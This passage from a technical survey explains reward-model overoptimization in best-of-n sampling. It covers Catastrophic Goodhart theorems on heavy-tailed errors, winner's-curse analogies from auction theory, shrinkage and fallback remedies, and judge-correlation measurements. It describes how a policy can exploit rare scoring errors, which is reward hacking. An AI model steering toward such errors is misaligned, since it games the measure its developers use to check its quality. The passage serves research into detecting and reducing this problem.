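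The same thing can happen without language models. In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) simulated an industry of 50 firms. Half of all new firms had high skill, and each firm's performance was its skill plus luck. In every period, new firms replaced the worst-performing 10%. When each firm kept its initial luck, the share of high-skill firms rose steadily if luck was normally distributed. If luck was very heavy-tailed, the share rose at first and then fell back toward 50%, because only firms with enormous luck survived that long. When luck was redrawn every period, selection worked even with heavy tails. Rescoring an answer with the same deterministic reward model is like keeping the same luck, because it repeats the same error.

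### Catastrophic Goodhart

Developers often use a KL penalty to limit the effects of reward-model errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examined when this penalty works. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if its upper tail shrinks more slowly than every decaying exponential, so that exp(ak)·P(X > k) grows without limit as k increases, for every positive a. Otherwise, the distribution is light-tailed.

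Their first theorem is that under a heavy-tailed distribution, the mean can be made as large as you like with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. Suppose the starting model's errors exceed k with probability 1/k³, so an error above 1,000 has a one-in-a-billion chance. A new model that produces such errors 1% of the time raises its average score by about 10 points or more, yet its KL divergence from the starting model is only 0.15 nats. If it instead produces errors above 100,000 one time in 10,000, it gains at least as much with a divergence of 0.0024 nats. The gain is the frequency times the size of the error, so it can stay the same as the errors get rarer and larger. The KL divergence is roughly the frequency times the logarithm of how much more common those answers have become. Under heavy tails, this logarithm grows too slowly to offset the falling frequency, so the divergence shrinks.

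The second theorem shows that the mean of a light-tailed quantity, by contrast, can't move far from its starting value without a corresponding increase in KL divergence. So if true reward is light-tailed and the score is heavy-tailed, a model can have an enormous average score with almost no KL divergence and no more true reward than the starting model. The third theorem extends this result from distributions of numbers to language models. It holds because the score depends only on the finished text, so a model can reach any reweighting of the possible texts by adjusting its next-word probabilities. None of the three theorems requires the errors to be independent of true reward.

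The fourth theorem gives conditions under which the KL penalty does work. If error and true reward are independent and light-tailed, and true reward has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as the penalty weakens. This is because the factor exp((t + e)/η) in the formula for the optimal policy splits into exp(t/η)·exp(e/η), and under independence the error's factor does not change the distribution of true reward. For a given η, true reward is therefore the same as it would be with a perfect reward model. The error only moves the policy further from its starting point, doubling the KL divergence in the normal example with both standard deviations equal to 1.

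The other two theorems replace the KL penalty with a score threshold and describe the mean true reward of the answers above it. Both assume that the error is independent of true reward. As the threshold rises, the mean falls back to the starting average if the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than true reward, so heavy-tailed error can cause the same problem without a KL penalty. The mean grows without limit if the error's tail shrinks faster than every exponential and true reward has no upper limit.

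Kwa and colleagues don't argue that training will always find the bad policies, because many other policies also score highly and the training process affects which one results. Capping the score would remove the problem, but a cap can cause other problems when true reward has a heavy tail. Their example is a trading program that stops taking huge gains and losses into account.

### Light-tailed reward models that still fail

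The same team looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia. Starling's scores looked roughly normal on 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat, but were ambiguous on random tokens. The Pythia model's scores on 30,000 strings of random tokens also looked roughly normal.

Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so the team also searched directly for high-scoring texts, using a method designed to find adversarial prompts. They found texts that scored only about two points above Llama's average and that Llama was extraordinarily unlikely to write. A model that produced the best of these texts 1% of the time would have a KL divergence from Llama of over 13 nats, about the same as choosing the best of 1.7 million candidates, but its average score would be less than 0.03 points higher.

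Light-tailed scores are good but not conclusive evidence of light-tailed errors, since a heavy tail in the error could cancel one in the true reward. Kwa and colleagues consider such cancellation unlikely. Their evidence is also limited because they searched only a tiny part of the space of possible texts.

If the errors in Gao and colleagues' experiments were light-tailed, Kwa and colleagues think true reward fell because the errors weren't independent of it. Features that raise the score undeservedly may also make an answer worse. For example, a reward model that overrates confident language will overrate confident false answers. Kwa and colleagues also suggest that a better search might find heavy tails in open reward models, or that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier-tailed errors than the two Kwa and colleagues tested. Their measurements can't show which explanation is right,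 because they observed scores and not errors. But the rare-exploit example shows that dependence is enough to make true reward fall sharply, even when all the errors are light-tailed.

### Errors with unequal spread

Dependence needn't take the form of systematically overrating bad answers. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true reward is standard normal. For answers with a true reward between −1 and 1, the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2, and for all others the score is exactly right. The error averages zero at every level of true reward. Yet the mean true reward is 0.74 among answers scoring at least 1, 0.57 among those scoring at least 2, and 0.34 among those scoring at least 3. An excellent answer can get a score of 3 only by being that good, which is rare, while a mediocre one needs only a moderately large error. At much higher thresholds the mean creeps back up and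 approaches 1. (The paper gives this limit as 0, but within the noisy group, answers with a true reward near 1 need the least error to pass, so they come to dominate.)

Gui and colleagues prove a more general result for the case where true reward stays within fixed limits and errors are normally distributed, with a spread that depends on true reward. As n grows, the winner's expected true reward approaches the level of true reward with the largest error spread. If bad answers have the noisiest scores, best-of-n eventually does worse than a random pick. Suppose half the answers have a true reward of 1 with an error spread of 1, and the other half have a true reward of −1 with an error spread of 2. The odds are almost 4 to 1 that an answer scoring 2 is good, but about 17 to 1 that an answer scoring 5 is bad. Overall ranking accuracy is a poor indicator of this problem. In one of their simulations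 where true reward began to fall as n grew, the scores had a rank accuracy of 0.83.

Unequal spread can cause trouble even when it is unrelated to quality. The organization theorist James March showed in 1991 that when very many firms compete, the top performer is likely to be the one with the most variable results, whatever its average. Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu developed this idea in 2012 with a model in which luck affects some people's results much more than others'. Extreme success suggests that someone is in the high-luck group, so the very top performers can be less able on average than those just below them. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) illustrates the model with 8,297 acts from the US music charts. Acts that had a top-20 hit reached about 40th to 45th place on average with their next single, while acts that peaked between 22nd and 30th had the best predicted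 follow-ups.

Suppose a reward model scores half of a prompt's candidates reliably, with an error spread of 0.5, and the other half badly, with an error spread of 3. Perhaps the second half use a format that was rare in its training data. True reward is standard normal in both halves, so reliability is 0.8 in the first and 0.1 in the second. At each score, the mean true reward depends on which half the answer probably came from:

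| Score | Chance that the reward model scored it reliably | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 41% | 0.78 |
| 3 | 11% | 0.53 |
| 4 | 1% | 0.43 |
| 5 | under 0.1% | 0.50 |

Expected true reward is higher at a score of 2 than at a score of 4, because very few reliably scored answers get as high as 4. The error here is light-tailed and independent of true reward, so expected true reward still grows without limit at extreme scores, as the theorems imply. But the theorems only describe the limit, so expected true reward can dip before then. Since best-of-n averages over a range of quantiles, a dip this shallow may appear in practice only as a plateau.

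### How much best-of-n can lose

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) studied how badly best-of-n can do on a single prompt when only the average size of the errors is known. They assume that scores and true rewards both lie between 0 and some maximum R. Their analysis uses ε², the mean squared error of the scores over the starting model's answers, and the coverage coefficient C, which measures how far a better policy π\* lies from the starting model π₀. C is the average of π\*(y|x)/π₀(y|x) over the better policy's answers, so it is 100 if π\* picks at random from the best 1% of the starting model's answers. The regret is the expected true reward of π\* minus that of the method being evaluated.

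No method can guarantee a regret below ¼·ε·√C. For best-of-n with enough candidates, Huang and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, the regret is at most

R·C·log(R/ε)/n + ε·√n

The first part shrinks as n grows, because a larger set of candidates is more likely to contain a good one. The second part, the possible damage from errors, follows from the density of the winner's quantile, n·uⁿ⁻¹. This density is never more than n, so best-of-n makes any answer at most n times as likely as it was in a single draw. The winner's mean squared error is therefore at most n·ε², and its mean error at most ε·√n. An exploit comes close to this limit if it makes up about one answer in n, which is just common enough to appear among the candidates, and has an error of about ε·√n, which is as large as the mean squared error allows at that frequency.

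With the best choice of n, the guaranteed regret shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3), and Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can't do better in general. Making ε 1,000 times smaller then reduces the regret only about 100-fold, while the ideal method would reduce it 1,000-fold. They give such a method, inference-time pessimism, which picks answers with a probability proportional to how far their scores exceed a cutoff, so the highest-scoring answer has an advantage but isn't always picked. A separate setting controls how strongly the method favors high scores, so its guarantee doesn't get worse as n grows.

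Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object to two of these assumptions. (Block is also an author of the earlier paper.) First, they argue that mean squared error poorly measures the mistakes that matter to best-of-n, because doubling every score, or adding an error shared by all candidates, changes the mean squared error but not which answer is chosen. They instead use the pairwise error δ, the share of random pairs of answers that the score puts in the wrong order, counting each tie as half an error.

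Second, they doubt that average true reward is the right goal when people only ever compare answers. Their goal is the win rate, the probability that the chosen answer is truly better than a fresh answer from the starting model. Under these assumptions, the regret of best-of-n is at most, up to a constant factor,

n·δ·log(1/δ) + E_M(π\*, π₀), with M = n/log(1/δ)

E_M is the part of the better policy's probability that a method cannot reproduce if it can make each answer at most M times as likely as before. For the policy that picks from the best 1% of answers, E_M is 1 − M/100 until M reaches 100, and zero after that. A lower bound proved for every method matches this up to a logarithmic factor. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n is therefore about as good as any method can be, and inference-time pessimism can be much worse by this measure.

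These results are compatible because they measure different losses. If the exploits in the earlier example (2% exploits, 64 candidates) had a true reward of −200 instead of −2, the average true reward of best-of-n would drop from −1 to about −145, but its win rate would only drop from about 27% to 26%, because a loss counts the same however bad the answer is. Average true reward is the better measure when rare disasters are the concern, and win rate is better when the only evidence is which answers people prefer. The true reward has to decide the wins, though, because if the reward model judges its own choices, best-of-n wins n/(n + 1) of the time by construction. Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026) point out in *Privacy Without Regret* that this can happen even when regret is high.

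In both papers, too many candidates can do harm. The first part of the win-rate bound still grows with n. As a remedy, Sriraman and Block suggest drawing N candidates, keeping the top fraction 1/M by score, and picking one of those at random. Their guarantee then improves as N grows, since M alone controls how strongly the method selects. In the 2% example, however, this works only if M is small, because at M = 50 the top fraction consists almost entirely of exploits.

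Neither bound would help a developer choose n for a reward model like the one in that example. The model orders 28% of pairs wrongly, so n·δ exceeds 1 once there are four candidates, and a win rate can never fall short by more than 1. A developer could find the peak from the quantile curve Q, but estimating the top of that curve requires trusted labels for the few answers that score highest.

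## What auction theory says about the winner's curse

Oil companies encountered the winner's curse when they bid against each other for drilling rights. Each company relied on its own uncertain estimate of what a tract was worth. Even if its estimates were right on average, it tended to win the tracts it overestimated and lose the ones it underestimated. Atlantic Richfield once won everything it bid on in a sale, which strained its budget for a couple of years. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, three employees, Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, then had the job of preventing a repeat. They named the curse in a 1971 paper, which argued that "the highest bidder tends to be one who has overvalued the prize". *On Competitive Bidding* later supported this hypothesis with a more general model.

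### Estimating value on the assumption of having won

In a common-value auction, the object is worth the same to every bidder, but nobody knows how much. Thaler (1988) suggested demonstrating the winner's curse by auctioning a jar of coins to a class. The average bid will probably be well below the value of the coins, and the winning bid above it.

The winner's curse is easy to calculate in the laboratory auctions reported in *Can we overcome the Winner's Curse by (behavioral) Auction Design?* (Levin and Reiss, 2020). In the main setting, four bidders each get an estimate drawn at random from within 18 points of the true value. If that value is 150, the estimates lie between 132 and 168. The four estimates divide this range into five gaps that average 7.2 points, so the highest estimate averages 168 − 7.2 = 160.8, which is 10.8 points too high. With seven bidders, the highest estimate averages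 13.5 points too high.

Because a bid matters only if it wins, EconPort, an economics teaching site, advises bidders to assume that their own estimate is the highest and discount it accordingly. The discount is 10.8 with four bidders and 13.5 with seven. More competition therefore calls for a lower valuation, although bidders may feel that they should bid harder. *Uncertainty, Experience and the "Winner's Curse" in OCS Lease Bidding* found this pattern in sales of offshore leases, where companies bid less when more rivals were bidding on a very uncertain tract. They did not do so in a sale where they had bid before and already owned closely related tracts.

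The right discount also depends on the auction's rules and on what the other bidders do. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) analyzes an auction with two bidders in which the winner pays the loser's bid. One bidder sees a number x and the other sees y, both random between 1 and 4. The object is worth x + y. A naive bidder expects the other number to be 2.5 and bids x + 2.5. If both bidders do this, the winner pays y + 2.5, and so loses money if x is below 2.5. In equilibrium, the bidder bids 2x, because a small change in a bid affects the outcome only when the two bids are nearly equal. In that case y is about x, so the object is worth about 2x. The winner then pays 2y and makes x − y, which is never negative. Experienced bidders in the laboratory bid about 1.34x + 1.99, which is between the two rules.

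Levin and Reiss report that people in many such experiments bid below their estimates, but not far enough below. Language models are prone to the curse too. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had five models bid in common-value auctions. As with people, the curse was worse for all five when winners paid their own bids than when they paid the second-highest bid.

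### The optimizer's curse

The same bias affects a decision-maker who has no rivals. James Smith and Robert Winkler called it the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option gets 0.85 less than estimated, on average. The table shows what happens when the true values are further apart. Its figures come from *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), which replaced simulation results that had understated the curse.

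| Gap between neighboring true values | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Disappointment is a poor measure of the damage that errors do to a choice, because it is greatest when the options are equally good and no choice loses any value. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes disappointment from regret in A/B tests, in which companies try out versions of a product on random groups of customers. Regret is the value lost by not picking the best version, so it depends only on which version the company picks, not on how good the company believed it to be.

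Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each estimate toward a prior expectation before comparing the options. If true values have mean μ and reliability is λ, the corrected estimate in the normal case is

μ + λ·(estimate − μ)

On average, the chosen option is then worth its corrected estimate. This is because the corrected estimate is the expected true value given everything the decision-maker has seen, so choosing using that same information can't bias it. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post that explains the paper, points out that the correction is only as good as the prior.

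The formula doesn't contain the number of options, whereas the bidder's discount grew with the number of bidders. They differ because a bidder sees only one estimate and has to infer from winning that the others were lower, while Smith and Winkler's decision-maker sees all of them. In the earlier normal case, suppose both standard deviations are 1, so that λ is one half, and the winning candidate scores 2 points above the prompt's mean. Shrinkage puts its true reward at 1 point above the mean, whether there were 4 candidates or 64. Subtracting the average overestimate instead would put it at 1.27 with 4 candidates (2 − 0.73) and 0.34 with 64 (2 − 1.66). Both methods are right on average over all winners, but only shrinkage is right on average for winners that score 2 points above the mean.

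### From bidders to candidates

We can apply the winner's curse to best-of-n by treating the n candidates as bidders and their scores as bids. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) make this comparison in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They argue that as n grows, best-of-n becomes more likely to choose an answer whose score greatly overestimates its quality.

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, derives both cases from a single rule for picking the highest judgment. In an auction, many evaluators judge one item, while in best-of-n, one evaluator judges many items. If bidders bid their estimates and the errors are normal with standard deviation σ, the winning bidder overestimates by σ·m(n) on average. In best-of-n, the overestimate is (1 − λ)·s·m(n), the normal-case formula from earlier. The two formulas agree when all candidates are equally good, because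 λ is then zero and all the variation in scores is error. Picking the highest judgment puts accurate judgments at a disadvantage. Among ten bidders, one who knows the exact value wins only if the other nine all underestimate it, which happens about once in 500 auctions. Similarly, an accurately scored answer will rarely beat many equally good answers with noisy scores.

An error shared by all bidders doesn't change who wins. Suppose the four bidders in the laboratory example all rely on the same faulty survey, which adds 20 points to every estimate. The same bidder wins, but the highest estimate now averages 180.8. Subtracting the 10.8-point discount for four bidders leaves 170, still 20 too high. More bidders wouldn't help, because the discount depends on how much the estimates differ, and the survey doesn't change those differences. Likewise, in best-of-n, no correction based on n removes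 the shared error b(x) from the winner's score.

The bidders in this example are judges who make the same mistake about one object. If they all overrate one candidate, their shared error can change the winner, and adding similar judges hardly helps. In Arbuzov's model, averaging k judges whose biases have correlation ρ reduces the variance of those biases to a fraction ρ + (1 − ρ)/k of its original size. With ρ = 0.9, twelve judges reduce bias about as well as 1.1 independent ones. The random noise in their average falls to 0.29 of one judge's noise, so the panel's verdicts become more consistent but stay almost as biased.

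Bidders in an auction can lower their bids to allow for the number of rivals and avoid overpaying, but a candidate's score in best-of-n doesn't depend on how many other candidates there are. The difference that matters more for remedies is that candidates vary in true reward, whereas an oil tract is worth the same whoever wins it. The winner's curse in the oil auction is therefore entirely a matter of price, while in best-of-n what matters is which candidate wins. A remedy that only brings the winning score closer to the true reward, without changing which candidate wins, doesn't improve the chosen answer.

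### Shading and shrinkage

Bidders protect themselves by shading, which means bidding less than they think the object is worth. Subtracting the same amount from every candidate's score doesn't change which answer best-of-n picks. A correction for n doesn't change the pick either, because all candidates for a prompt share the same n.

Shrinkage doesn't help either if it treats all candidates alike. Suppose three candidates score 1, 2 and 4 points above the prompt's mean and λ is one half. Their corrected estimates are 0.5, 1 and 2 points above the mean. The winner's estimate is now right on average, but the same candidate wins. Equal shrinkage can never reorder candidates, because μ + λ·(r − μ) rises with the score r whenever λ is positive.

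Correcting for reliability can change which answer is chosen if some scores are more reliable than others. In the previous section's example, half the answers were in a format that the reward model scored unreliably, with a reliability of 0.1 compared with 0.8 for the rest. An answer in that format with a score of 3 has an expected true reward of 0.3, while an answer from the rest with a score of 2 has 1.6, so the second is the better choice. To use this correction, a developer has to know which scores are unreliable. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a related idea, pessimistic selection, to best-of-n by penalizing uncertain scores.

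Shrinkage can also change the choice when errors aren't normal, even if the same correction rule applies to every candidate. In the rare-exploit example, 2% of candidates scored 6 and had a true reward of −2. Someone who knew this would correct a score of 6 to about −2 and a score of 2 to about 1, and would choose the candidate that scored 2. But learning this rule requires trusted labels for the highest-scoring answers.

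### A reserve score with a fallback

Sellers often set a reserve price and keep the object if nobody bids that much. Similarly, a best-of-n system could replace the winning candidate with a fallback, such as a standard refusal or a referral to a human, if the candidate isn't good enough. The size of the winner's estimate then matters as well as its rank. If the fallback is worth 1 point more than the prompt's average answer and λ is one half, the candidate should need to score at least 2 points above that average, because a score 1.5 points above it predicts a true reward only 0.75 points above it.

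Shared error matters here, as it does for any fixed threshold. If the reward model overrates every answer to the prompt by 4 points, even an average answer will clear a threshold of 2. *ZeroPoint* (2026) makes the same point about a model that chooses among listed options or rejects them all.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, worked out the best rule for one such decision. In their experiments, a language model proposes K new versions of its own instructions, scores each on a small set of tasks, and compares them with the current version, which serves as the fallback. The measured gain of version k is its true gain, plus an error c shared by all K versions (they face the same current version and the same tasks), plus an error of its own. Let μ and s² be the mean and variance of the true gains, v_c the variance of the shared error and v the variance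 of each version's own error, all normal and independent. The expected true gain of a version is then

μ + λ·(its measured gain − average measured gain) + [s²/(s² + v + K·v_c)]·(average measured gain − μ)

with λ = s²/(s² + v). Only the middle term differs between versions, and c cancels there. The last term determines how much of the average improvement to believe, and a larger shared error makes it smaller. Suppose a typical proposal does harm (μ = −2), all three standard deviations are 2 points, and four proposals have measured gains of 4, 1, 0 and −1. The best one's expected gain is −2 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 0, so a measured gain of 4 points is worth nothing. Without any shared error it would be worth 1 point.

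Hu and Tang tested this on Qwen models, with 600 extra tasks to measure true gains. When they selected on 16 tasks, the best proposal's true lead over its group's average was 1 to 51% of its measured lead. Shrinking the measured leads by a reliability estimated from the scores reduced the error in their average from 5 points to no more than 0.6 points. But over whole runs, which made many decisions using the same 16 tasks, their version of the rule ended 2.1 points behind accepting any proposal that scored better than the current version (p = 0.06), possibly because the current version had been selected partly by luck and its inflated score already made it hard to beat.

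Shrinkage also couldn't remove the shared error. Across 151 runs, it largely corrected the reported gains on average, but in individual settings they were still off by −8.5 to +5.8 points. Scoring the first and current versions on 64 fresh tasks removed the average bias and cut the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. These results are about task scores. For a reward model, the equivalent of fresh tasks would be new labels from a trusted source.

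Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, did test a reserve score on a reward model. Their method lets annotators reject all the answers to a prompt. The score is then

r(x, y) = log P(annotator picks y) − log P(annotator rejects all)

A positive score now means that an answer is better than nothing, whereas zero has no particular meaning in an ordinary Bradley–Terry score. The system generates candidates in small batches, stops once one passes the threshold, and uses the fallback if none does. In an experiment with movie reviews, false acceptances under ordinary best-of-n more than doubled between 1 and 32 candidates, and the reserve score reduced them by 70%. When Rho and Lee tuned the method for speed, it was 22% faster than the baseline.

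The zero point is easy to get wrong. If developers increase the share of rejections in the training data, every score shifts by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same but the system accepts too few answers. *ZeroPoint* also suggests that the reference level may matter less than the examples used to train it. Most of the benefit came from training on cases where no option was right, and a simple "none of these" category trained on the same cases did almost as well.

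### The runner-up's score

In some auctions, the winner pays the second-highest bid. Levin and Reiss designed a related rule under which bidders can safely bid their own estimates. The winner pays the value estimated from all the bids, with the highest bid lowered to match the second-highest. In their main setting, the best estimate of the value is the average of the highest and lowest bids. If the bids are 120, 110, 100 and 90, the winner pays (110 + 90)/2 = 100. The winner gains nothing by bidding lower, since the price doesn't depend on the winner's own bid.

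They also tried a simpler rule, under which the winner pays the average of all the bids after the highest is replaced by the second-highest, or 102.5 in this example. In the laboratory, the first rule led to less overbidding than auctions in which winners pay their own bids, but more than open auctions in which people watch their rivals drop out. The simpler rule did as well as the open auctions, though the first rule is better in theory because it leaves no bidder with regrets.

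For best-of-n, a payment rule can at most improve the estimate of the winner's quality, and the runner-up's raw score is an unreliable estimate of it. In the normal case with λ = ½, the winner's true reward averages 0.73 with 4 candidates, while the runner-up's score averages 0.42. These averages are 1.25 and 1.82 with 16 candidates, and 1.66 and about 2.8 with 64. The runner-up's score goes from too low to too high because, as n grows, the gap between the top two scores narrows and the winner's overestimate increases.

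A developer could instead choose the runner-up itself. This has no counterpart in the auctions, which still give the object to the highest bidder. It would usually lose some quality, but it would avoid any exploit that appears in only one candidate. Nobody appears to have tested either runner-up rule on a reward model.

### Random choice among acceptable candidates

*Countering the winner's curse* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2020) shows that a seller can sometimes earn more by not favoring the highest bidder. In the paper's model, each bidder has an independent signal, and the object's value to every bidder is the highest of these signals. In an ordinary auction, winning means that nobody had a higher signal, so bidders bid cautiously. The seller can instead post a price that every bidder would accept and pick the buyer at random. The buyer then learns nothing about the other signals from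 winning, so there is no winner's curse. With two bidders and signals spread evenly between 0 and 1, the posted price is 0.5, while an auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid brings in only 0.33 on average.

If the seller is willing to keep the object when all signals are low, it can do better still by favoring bidders with lower signals. Winning is then good news for a bidder with a low signal, because it suggests that someone else had a high one. Bergemann and colleagues call this a "winner's blessing".

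Random allocation loses no value in their model because the object is worth the same to every bidder. In best-of-n, candidates differ in true reward, so choosing at random gives up some quality in exchange for protection against large errors. The table compares several selection rules on 16 candidates from the earlier normal case, with and without the 2% of exploits.

| Rule | Mean true reward without exploits | Mean true reward with 2% exploits |
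|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 1.25 | 0.35 |
| Runner-up | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Random choice among the top four | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Highest score, excluding known exploits | 1.25 | 1.24 |

The runner-up does well here only because exploits are rare. With 64 candidates, two or more exploits appear 37% of the time, and the runner-up's mean true reward drops to about 0.24. Random choice protects against large errors without any information about which scores are wrong, but the last row shows how much more that information would help.

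Soft best-of-n picks each candidate with a probability proportional to exp(β·score). A large β makes it almost the same as best-of-n, and β = 0 makes every candidate equally likely. Khalaf and colleagues applied it to language models as a hedge against the winner's curse. For models that control robots, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found only a modest benefit with 75 candidates. No single β was best on both of the paper's performance measures for every type of error.

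### Choosing a reward for a model that responds to it

A language model that optimizes against a reward model changes its answers in response, although individual candidates don't respond strategically to their scores. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, treat this as a Stackelberg game, in which the leader first chooses a reward function and the follower, a language model, then optimizes it under a KL penalty. The leader wants the answers to be as useful as possible, but a reward equal to true usefulness doesn't necessarily achieve this best.

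In their example, a model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With η = 1, using those values as rewards raises the neutral answer's share to only 23%, for an average value of 1.23. Using rewards of 0 and 3 instead raises it to 69%, for an average value of 1.69. Exaggerating the difference compensates for the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its original behavior.

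The team proved that if rewards must lie between 0 and some limit B, the best reward function gives B to answers worth more than a threshold m(x) and zero to answers worth less. The threshold equals the average value of the optimized model's answers to that prompt, because making an answer more likely raises the average only if the answer is better than average. The team estimates the threshold from a sample of the original model's answers. It tries a value of m(x), checks whether the resulting average would be above or below it, and narrows the range until the two agree. In tests with methods that steer a language model as it writes, this shaping won or tied more than 66% of comparisons on average against each alternative, with GPT-4 as the judge.

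Shared error doesn't change which answers clear this threshold, as it can with a fixed reserve score. If the reward model overrates every answer to a prompt by 4 points, m(x) also rises by 4, and the same answers clear it. Idiosyncratic errors remain, because the derivation treats the learned score as the user's true utility. The limit B caps how much a high score can count. In the rare-exploit example with η = 1, exploits scoring 6 make up 75% of the optimized model's answers with raw scores, but 16% with the threshold rule and B = 3. But if the exploits scored 60, they would raise the threshold to about 17. No ordinary answer would then earn any reward, and exploits would make up 29% of the answers.

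## Measurements of shared and candidate-level variation in scores

Researchers can't determine b(x) and e(x, y) from a single score, so they score several answers to each of many prompts and compare how much the scores vary between prompts with how much they vary within a prompt. If they have trusted labels for the same answers, they can also check whether the labels vary in the same way.

### Between-prompt shares and within-prompt correlations

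Suppose a reward model scores k answers to each prompt, and let W be the average variance of the scores within a prompt. The variance of the prompts' mean scores includes W/k of chance variation, because each mean is taken over only k answers. Subtracting W/k gives the between-prompt variance B, and the between-prompt share is B/(B + W). This share is also the expected correlation between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The estimate can be slightly negative if prompts hardly differ.

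In the earlier example of pooled selection, prompt A's answers had true rewards of 1 to 3 but scores of 5 to 7, while prompt B's had true rewards and scores of 4 to 6. The between-prompt share is 81% for true reward but only 14% for the scores. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that the shared error is small, but here all of the error is shared. The share is low because the four extra points on prompt A turn a real three-point deficit into a one-point lead. Write t̄(x) for the mean true reward of a prompt's answers. The variance of scores between prompts is then

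Var(t̄) + Var(b) + 2·Cov(t̄, b)

and scores alone can't separate these terms. Variance within prompts likewise mixes true reward with idiosyncratic error.

Labels help, but they usually have different units from the scores, so researchers tend to correlate the two instead of subtracting one from the other. The overall correlation pools the answers to all prompts. The within-prompt correlation does too, but only after subtracting each prompt's mean score from its scores and its mean label from its labels. In the example, the overall correlation is −0.05, but the within-prompt correlation is 1.

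In the Gaussian case, the within-prompt correlation is √λ. Best-of-n also captures a fraction √λ of the possible gain, because the gain is λ·s·m(n) with the actual scores and σₜ·m(n) with perfect ones. Landesberg derives the same result. With a correlation of 0.5, best-of-n therefore captures half the possible gain at any n. Random noise in the labels makes the measured correlation too low.

### High overall agreement with weak selection

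Landesberg compared the two correlations on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. Each prompt had four serious candidates. Three came from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, two of them under the same instructions, and the fourth came from a larger Llama model. GPT-5 scored each candidate separately from 0 to 100, and Landesberg used labels supplied with the data as a proxy for true reward.

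The correlation between scores and labels was 0.47 overall but 0.27 within prompts. The highest-scoring candidate was the best one 32% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and choosing it captured 21% of the possible gain over a random choice. Most of the agreement came from differences between prompts, which accounted for 74% of the variance in scores and 81% of the variance in labels. Agreement within prompts contributed only about 0.06 of the overall correlation (√(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27), which would still have been about 0.41 if the score differences within each prompt had been pure noise.

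GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of pairs of candidates for the same prompt tied. On 99% of prompts, at least two candidates tied for first place. Landesberg names these ties as one reason why selection captured 21% of the possible gain rather than the 27% that the normal case predicts. Having only 20 levels should do little harm, since rounding continuous scores to 20 levels in a simulation in the same paper reduced the captured gain only from 57.6% to 54.9%. The larger problem seems to be that GPT-5 tended to give all the candidates for a prompt the same score. Averaging five scores per candidate reduced ties for first place from 99% to 29% of prompts in a sample of 500, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

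Asking GPT-5 to compare two answers directly worked much better. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the captured gain rose from 21% to 61%. Among pairs whose separate scores had tied but whose labels differed, GPT-5 was right 78.5% of the time when it chose an answer. Removing shared error can't explain the improvement, because subtracting one separate score from the other already cancels b(x). GPT-5 could evidently detect differences that were missing from its separate scores. About 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which made the overall figures look better.

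The results with four candidates conflict. On 3,741 prompts, combining whatever comparisons were available captured 51% of the possible gain, against 21% for separate scores, but hardly any of those prompts had comparisons for all six pairs. When Landesberg ran all six comparisons, they did worse than separate scores, capturing 12% against 26% for GPT-4.1 mini on 100 prompts and 69% against 80% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts. These samples are small, and GPT-5's separate scores did so much better than the 21% in the main benchmark that the two experiments are hardly comparable.

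Five judges scored the answers to a shared sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Possible gain captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

The captured gain is close to the within-prompt correlation for every judge, as in the normal case.

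All of these figures depend on which answers are in the set. Adding one deliberately bad answer per prompt raised GPT-5's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and the captured gain from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at telling the other answers apart. In a small pilot, Landesberg instead drew four answers to each of 24 prompts from a single model, as developers often do with best-of-n. GPT-4.1 mini's choices captured only 2% of the possible gain, despite an overall correlation of 0.70. On 512 math problems, where only 30% of the variance in labels (right or wrong) lay between prompts, the overall and within-prompt correlations were closer, at 0.38 and 0.30.

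### Reward models against human ratings

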